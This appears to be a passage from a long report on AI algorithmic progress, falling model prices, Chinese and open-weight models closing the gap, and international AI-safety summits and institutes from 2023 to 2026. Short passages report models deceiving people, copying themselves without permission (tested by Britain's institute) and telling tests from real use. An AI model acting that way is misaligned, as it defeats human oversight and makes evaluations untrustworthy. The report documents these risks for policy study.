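It may not be possible to divide the credit between new ideas and more compute. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones, where they help little. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text) might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient.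 A developer without the chips for a large run would hardly benefit, so the gain depends on both the idea and the compute.

Estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly efficiency gain at 16 to 60 times for models released from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. An earlier study by Ho and others found a gain of about three times for pre-training alone. MIRI measures how much less compute later models need to match a score already reached, so the gain looks larger when the first model to reach that score used compute inefficiently. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 almost matched Grok 4's ECI score five months later with less than a hundredth of the compute, by Epoch's estimates. That difference probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency as much as five months of better algorithms.

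In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, so it does not omit a large amount of post-training compute. Because the claim covers only most of the models, Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

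This is good evidence that ever-larger training runs were not the main driver of progress at Anthropic, but the same may not be true of other companies. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need many experimental runs to find a better method, so a company with more chips can try more ideas, even if its final training runs stay the same size.

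One reason to credit reinforcement learning is that progress sped up in 2024, at roughly the time the first reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change that year but about doubled in late 2025. This would make sense if each company sped up when it scaled up reinforcement learning. Other observers credit Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, and public test scores are too sparse to show which explanation is right.

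### Falling prices

As models became more efficient, the price of a fixed level of performance fell quickly. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Maslej et al., 2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU exam questions. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

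Prices fell more slowly at a higher level of performance. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The figure is rough, because 45 months before the September 2026 report is late 2022, before GPT-4 came out. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output price by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026.

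Customers who switch to a reasoning model can pay more per question even when each token costs less, because the model may produce thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line reply.

### How the know-how spread

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle. A leading company releases a model built on a new advance, other developers work out how to reproduce it and close the gap, and then someone makes the next advance. The article divides the period into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model fell by about half. Three eras are too few to establish a law, and the result depends on which models and tests the team picked.

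Some know-how spread because companies published it. Google described the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models, in a 2017 paper, and DeepMind published its Chinchilla results. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1 and hid the model's full chain of thought, but its results still showed other developers that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth trying.

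Open weights let developers start from a finished model. The timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023. Lambert distinguishes open weights from open source, which also requires the training data and code. Few companies release all three, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers can adapt these models but don't have all the information needed to reproduce them.

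Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen on them. The resulting model solved 72.6% of problems on the same olympiad qualifying exam. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of that size with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47%. For a smaller model, distillation worked better and took much less computing power.

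OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, but that some web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, yet V3 scores about seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

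The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, a figure that soon alarmed investors and politicians. The report multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It is a reasonable estimate of what one successful run would cost a team that already knew what to do. DeepSeek's total spending was higher, so comparing the figure with an American company's whole budget is a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison V3 was several times cheaper, but it came out six months later, when costs were falling fast everywhere.

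R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. The training problems were mostly in mathematics and code. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, a program scored them, and the training algorithm made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's score on the olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the model began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further rounds of training, mainly to make the reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8% on the exam, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

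DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. It also published the method and the weights, so other developers could study a working reasoning model four months after OpenAI introduced the idea.

### How large is the gap?

The best-known evidence that China had caught up comes from the AI Index (Maslej et al.), which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one on MMLU by 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 and by only 0.3 a year later. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the lead fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. But on MMMU, which includes questions about images, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1.

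MMLU was nearly saturated by late 2024, so a tiny lead on it is weak evidence of parity. The ECI includes harder tests, and on that scale the gap did not close steadily. For each Chinese model, the table shows how much earlier the first American model with an equal or higher Epoch AI score was released.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American record at the time | Gap in points | Lag in days |
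|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 | 229 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 | 133 |

The lag measured for any one model can easily be wrong by several months, because record scores rise in jumps. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 146.5. The first American model to reach that level was o3, which scored 147.1 and came out 229 days earlier, on 16 April. If V3.2 had scored 1.1 points higher, which is within the margin of error for its score, the first American model to match it would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been only 116 days.

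The choice of index also matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the same rule to a different index and found that R1 was 130 days behind instead of 34, and Kimi K3 95 days instead of 133. Averages are more reliable. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, were on average about three months and 7 ECI points behind the best closed ones. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months and 8 points. Given the uncertainty, the gap has probably held roughly steady since 2025.

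### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Developers know which tests buyers look at and can tune their models for them. The gap tends to be wider on newer or more specialised tests. Barry finds that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

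Mozilla, which favours open models, lists some large remaining gaps between them and closed models. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which means graders should prefer its output about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. But Kimi K3 almost matched the best closed model at working in a computer terminal and led a ranking for building web pages. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. By contrast, they argue, Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

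The United States also has far more computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in its database of large AI clusters, and China had 15%. The database covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too large to ignore. A country can train one excellent model with a small share of the world's chips, but it needs many more to run thousands of experiments, serve hundreds of millions of users or deploy large teams of agents. American export controls make those chips harder for Chinese companies to get.

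According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index where the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the leading companies may be further ahead with models they have not released.

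A three-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.35 times as long. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

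## What did governments promise on AI safety in 2023 and 2024?

Before ChatGPT, governments that worried about AI mostly worried about systems already in use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this in Britain, where a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. In July 2022, sixteen months before Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, ministers were still telling regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance to new rules.

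### The warnings of 2023

ChatGPT showed AI's progress to people who had never looked at a benchmark. Kraus cites a Pew poll finding that 58% of American adults had heard of it within four months of its release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

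The signatories, eventually almost 32,000 of them, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, which never happened, labs and independent experts were supposed to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new models safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked governments for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, among other measures.

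On 30 May a second group published a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence, which said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. No leader from Meta did. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept it brief to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The sentence proposed no policy, which probably helps explain why company heads racing to build the technology could sign it. It left governments to decide what making extinction risk a priority would involve.

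### The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration

Governments and companies answered with five main texts in seven months.

| Text | Date | Who agreed | What they undertook, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders, on behalf of no company | Ask developers to take 11 voluntary actions; no deadline |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on research and policy; meet again in 2024 |
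| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support safety institutes and links between them; no deadline |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Try to draft proposals on severe-risk thresholds before that summit |

The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. On the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the G7's leaders called on developers to commit to the code (G7, 2023).

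The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to test models before and after release, report their limits publicly, share information about incidents and guard model weights against theft. It asks developers to check whether models could help people with weapons or cyber-attacks, or could copy themselves. It also lists bias, breaches of privacy and disinformation as risks.

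Developers were to do all this in proportion to the risk, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The code's one flat prohibition is on developing or deploying AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but the G7 neither defined "substantial" nor named anyone to judge it. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, as saying that the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the White House. The code therefore added little to what those companies had promised.

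In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their promises were much weaker than this warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ between countries. They "encourage[d]" developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, in whatever way suited the context. They also recommended that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

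The declaration's main achievement was its list of signatories. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. But the text was loose enough that signing it committed governments to little. The signatures are therefore better evidence that governments agreed about the danger than that they would make sacrifices to reduce it.

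China was not part of the more practical agreement reached the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and backed cooperation on testing. Governments needed staff who could do such tests. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, the United States launched an institute that November, and Japan, Canada and South Korea later announced plans for their own. None of these steps gave officials the power to block new models. Ritchie and colleagues explain that Britain set up its institute to monitor risks but chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models, whereas the EU was about to do so in its AI Act.

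### What governments added at Seoul

In May 2024 the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also stated a "shared ambition" to link their safety institutes in a network, through which staff might exchange test methods and information about models. The United States announced the network that autumn.

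Ministers from a larger group of countries described extreme risks more specifically than any earlier government text had. They said a model could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France, but they did not commit to turning those proposals into rules.

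China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are missing from the ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. Competitiveness was already part of these meetings before 2025. The ministers gave innovation its own section of four paragraphs, compared with six for safety. They supported using AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to "revolutionize productivity", and making it easier for start-ups to access AI resources.

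### How the company commitments worked on paper

The 16 companies made the firmest promise of the period. They included the leading American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the terms.

Each company would decide which severe risks it considered intolerable and set checkable thresholds. It could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, or by the model's safeguards and the setting in which people use it. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would then assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and track how close they were to a threshold.

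Suppose a company decides that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could guide a biology student through making a pathogen, and tests suggest that its new model can. The company may still release the model if it judges that safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. It might train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, and protect the weights so that a thief can't remove these safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

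This promise was serious because it had a deadline, required each company to publish something that outsiders could read, and included a condition for stopping. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models. The promise is weaker because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one could halt its model and the other could release its own, and both would have kept their word. The terms provide for advice from governments and outside testers, but mostly "as appropriate". Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm, and may revise their approach if they explain why in public.

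These commitments were voluntary, so no government could fine a company for breaking them. The Seoul leaders' declaration only "notes" them, rather than adopting them as policy. China Daily reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same summit that companies and governments were still deploying AI with little oversight or accountability.

### The United States and China

A week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to the meeting in California in November 2023. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to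 *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). The blog Geopolitechs, which covered China's account of the talks, found very limited consensus and no material outcome.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kraus suggests that Biden's talks with Xi, including this agreement, may have been the most significant part of his administration's AI diplomacy. The agreement was narrow and neither side created a way to verify it, but it covered the decision where a machine's error could do the most damage. It also showed that rivals who would not discuss limits on chips or models could still agree about one use of AI that both had reason to fear.

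### A shared account of the evidence

The governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which has lasted longer than most of their other plans. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat. Specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. China has a nominee on the 2026 panel, but the United States does not. Governments can comment, but the writers have full discretion over the content. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments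 approve the summary line by line.

The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. Its 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". AI models change within months, while good evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that does nothing or makes things worse, but one that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm.

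The same edition has examples of both acting too early and waiting too long. Some governments set duties for developers according to a model's training compute, which reasoning models have since made a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Waiting can also cause harm. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a regulator who relied on those scores would not have learned of the problem until it had harmed people.

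More time won't necessarily settle the matter, because developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, and outsiders can't afford to repeat a leading company's training run. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

The Seoul commitments partly address disagreement over how likely a particular danger is by letting a company decide in advance what it will do if the danger appears. This still depends on tests that can detect the danger, and developers will sometimes have to act on uncertain results. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. That seems sensible, but it left the decision with the company that had the most to gain from a release.

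Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one edition of their report a year was too few to keep up with the pace of change, and they began to publish interim updates.

### How strong was the safety priority?

When political interest in AI safety was at its height, presidents and prime ministers paid attention to it, governments put new money into it, and the United States and China could both accept its vocabulary, but there was very little law. Biden's order and the EU AI Act created some binding duties, but none of the international texts did. Britain, which had done most to start the process, still had no binding rules for frontier developers when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, although the government elected in 2024 had promised to introduce them.

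Governments also supported AI safety measures less at home than at the summits. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, argued for self-regulation instead of binding EU rules on general-purpose models. Kraus links the French position to the start-up Mistral and to hopes for European companies in a "global race". Governments that later put competitiveness first therefore had less safety policy to undo than their 2023 statements suggest.

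Some critics thought this attention had gone to the wrong dangers. The pause letter's first citation was a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others. They publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it dwelt on hypothetical future systems and distracted from exploited workers, data taken without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. Before Bletchley, more than 100 campaigners, unions and experts told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the people AI was already affecting.

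Defenders of the focus on extreme risk denied that anyone had to choose between addressing extreme risks and addressing present harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said it was crucial to address harms people were already suffering, but that societies also needed to prepare for worse ones. His example was pandemics, which few members of the public had thought about before COVID-19. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter asking for American policies on both present harms and emerging threats.

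The texts partly support both sides. The G7 code covers bias and privacy at length, and the Bletchley Declaration also mentions them. But the most concrete mechanism, with its thresholds and promise to stop, applies only to severe risks. The meetings produced nothing comparable for harms such as a biased system refusing someone a loan.

It is harder to show whether attention to extreme risks crowded out stronger protections against present harms. Britain offers a rough test, because bias and discrimination dominated its discussions of AI regulation for years before ChatGPT. During those years, ministers relied on existing regulators, favoured light regulation and passed no general AI law. Their reluctance to regulate came before their interest in extinction risk, so it is doubtful that they would have introduced much stronger protections against present harms if nobody had raised that risk.

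## How did international meetings and safety institutes change from 2025?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Ministers had also hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds by then. *France's AI Action Summit*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many of the companies published their frameworks on time, but none presented one at the summit. They showed new products instead, and the governments' closing statement contained no thresholds.

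### From Bletchley to Paris

France called the event the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger than Britain's Bletchley meeting. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investors to France.

The AI Action Summit in Paris closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement was optimistic about AI, as was the earlier Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". But the Bletchley governments also warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while the Paris signatories listed six priorities: wider access, ethical and safe AI, innovation without market concentration, good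 effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation.

The signatories of the 2025 Paris summit statement gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of human control. Safety was certainly no longer the main subject, though CSIS slightly overstates the change when it concludes that the concept of AI safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents.

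The signatories made few practical plans. They backed a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits, but made no substantial commitments on it.

About 60 governments and regional bodies signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The Americans declined to explain why, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

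In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it because it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that the prime minister's office denied following the American lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

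### Vance's speech and the investment pledges

The American vice president, JD Vance, stated his priorities more bluntly than the statement did. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He promised on behalf of the Trump administration that American AI would remain the world's standard and other countries' preferred choice, that regulation would not be excessive, that American systems would be free of ideological bias, and that AI would create jobs for American workers.

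Vance spent much of the speech arguing that power stations and chip factories would decide the contest, rather than "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised two EU laws, on online content and data protection, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also argued that the firms asking most loudly for safety rules often already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom such rules would protect.

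That last argument has some merit, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. But it's a poor general test of a safety proposal, because the biggest companies don't always want more rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's main AI safety bill the year before.

Vance still left some room for safety. Near the end of his speech, he said that safety concerns don't all "go out the window, but focus matters", and he had earlier promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. The concerns he kept were mostly about national security.

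Governments also used the summit to announce investment. France said it had secured commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She said global leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced the InvestAI plan. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission would add €50 billion. These pledges are better evidence of what leaders wanted to be seen doing than of how much was later spent.

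### The G7, Munich and NATO

G7 leaders (2025) went further than the Paris signatories when they met in Canada that June. Their *Statement on AI for Prosperity* does not contain the word "safety", and "safe" appears only in the title of an earlier plan. "Competitiveness" appears five times, counting an annex on AI adoption. The only dangers the leaders called risks were "disruption and exclusion" for developing countries, a worry about missing out on AI.

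Most of the G7 leaders' promises concerned adoption. Canada would run a "Grand Challenge" to get AI into public services, small firms would get help with computing power and skills, and ministers would write a plan on AI and energy by the end of the year. The leaders kept the Hiroshima code of 2023 but now presented it mainly as a way to make customers trust AI enough to buy it.

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has counted the AI commitments leaders made at each summit. In 2018, 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. In 2025, leaders made 47, more than a third of all their commitments that year, and the emphasis had moved away from risk. Donald Trump was the US president both times, so who represented the United States can't alone explain the change.

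The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, changed less. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised there to act against deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, Kyle announced the British institute's new name there. NATO, the Western military alliance, kept its 2021 principles of responsible use but put more emphasis on speed. In 2025 it bought an AI-enabled command system from the American company Palantir and adopted a plan to bring new technologies into service within two years. NATO's changes are weaker evidence of a turn from safety than the summits are, because a military alliance exists to keep ahead of rivals.

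### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to take place in the global South, and it drew hundreds of thousands of participants, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Fortune put the accompanying investment boost at $200 billion (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers access to AI resources, economic growth, trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. They used the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. They promised only to "take note" of most of the new initiatives.

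An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the total had reached 91 by 24 February. The signatories included China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Since all of these governments accepted the declaration, it probably committed them to little.

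The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, also signed the New Delhi one in 2026. The New Delhi text does not mention diversity, inclusion or a United Nations role in governing AI, which reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. Britain's decision is harder to explain, because the new text contains nothing on national security and is no clearer than the Paris one about how global governance would work in practice. If those were really Britain's objections in 2025, they should have applied at least as strongly in 2026. Perhaps the government had come to expect less of summit declarations, or found it easier to sign when Washington did.

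The companies in New Delhi also made new voluntary commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers. They agreed to improve the testing of models in more languages and to share aggregated data on how people use AI, which could help governments track its effects on jobs. Both commitments are useful, but unlike the Seoul commitments, neither obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model.

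| Text | Endorsed by | Main subjects | Treatment of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier risks, shared research, national policy | Possible "catastrophic" harm, deliberate or not |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and blocs, not the US or UK | Access, jobs, energy, sustainability | One paragraph, naming only information integrity |
| G7, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Adoption by governments and small firms | No "safety"; risks of disruption and exclusion |
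| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | Access, skills, growth, science | No "safety" or "risk"; some language on security |

### Britain's institute grew

The institutes' work is better evidence of a real change in policy than summit declarations, whose wording can change while officials carry on with much the same work. Britain's institute began with a remit that ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) set out the changes that would come with its new name. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Other programmes in Kyle's department would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which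 supports technical and social remedies for discrimination.

The institute's funding did not fall. DSIT, the department that runs it, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is almost twice the 2025/26 allocation, though the yearly increase will be smaller if the government spreads the money over several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the £120 million as part of a package that also aims to help British AI firms grow.

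These sums are still small for British technology policy. The institute's £66 million was about 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget that year. DSIT also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which it launched in November 2025 to build up British AI.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before release, advise British and allied governments, and manage more than £15 million in research grants. Their tests showed that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months at cyber tasks through most of 2025, but that the gap had narrowed by 2026.

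Some of the AI Security Institute's work goes well beyond crime and weapons. In a study in the journal *Science*, researchers from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with AI models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. This research is very close to the work on misinformation in the institute's original remit. The institute also tests for skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on two sets of these tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

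### The American institute took on other jobs

President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to test advanced models, write guidance for developers and support safety research. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, far less than Britain spent on its own institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, and it tested models from both companies jointly with the British institute.

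Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

But the department kept much of the old work on CAISI's list of tasks. It still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards.

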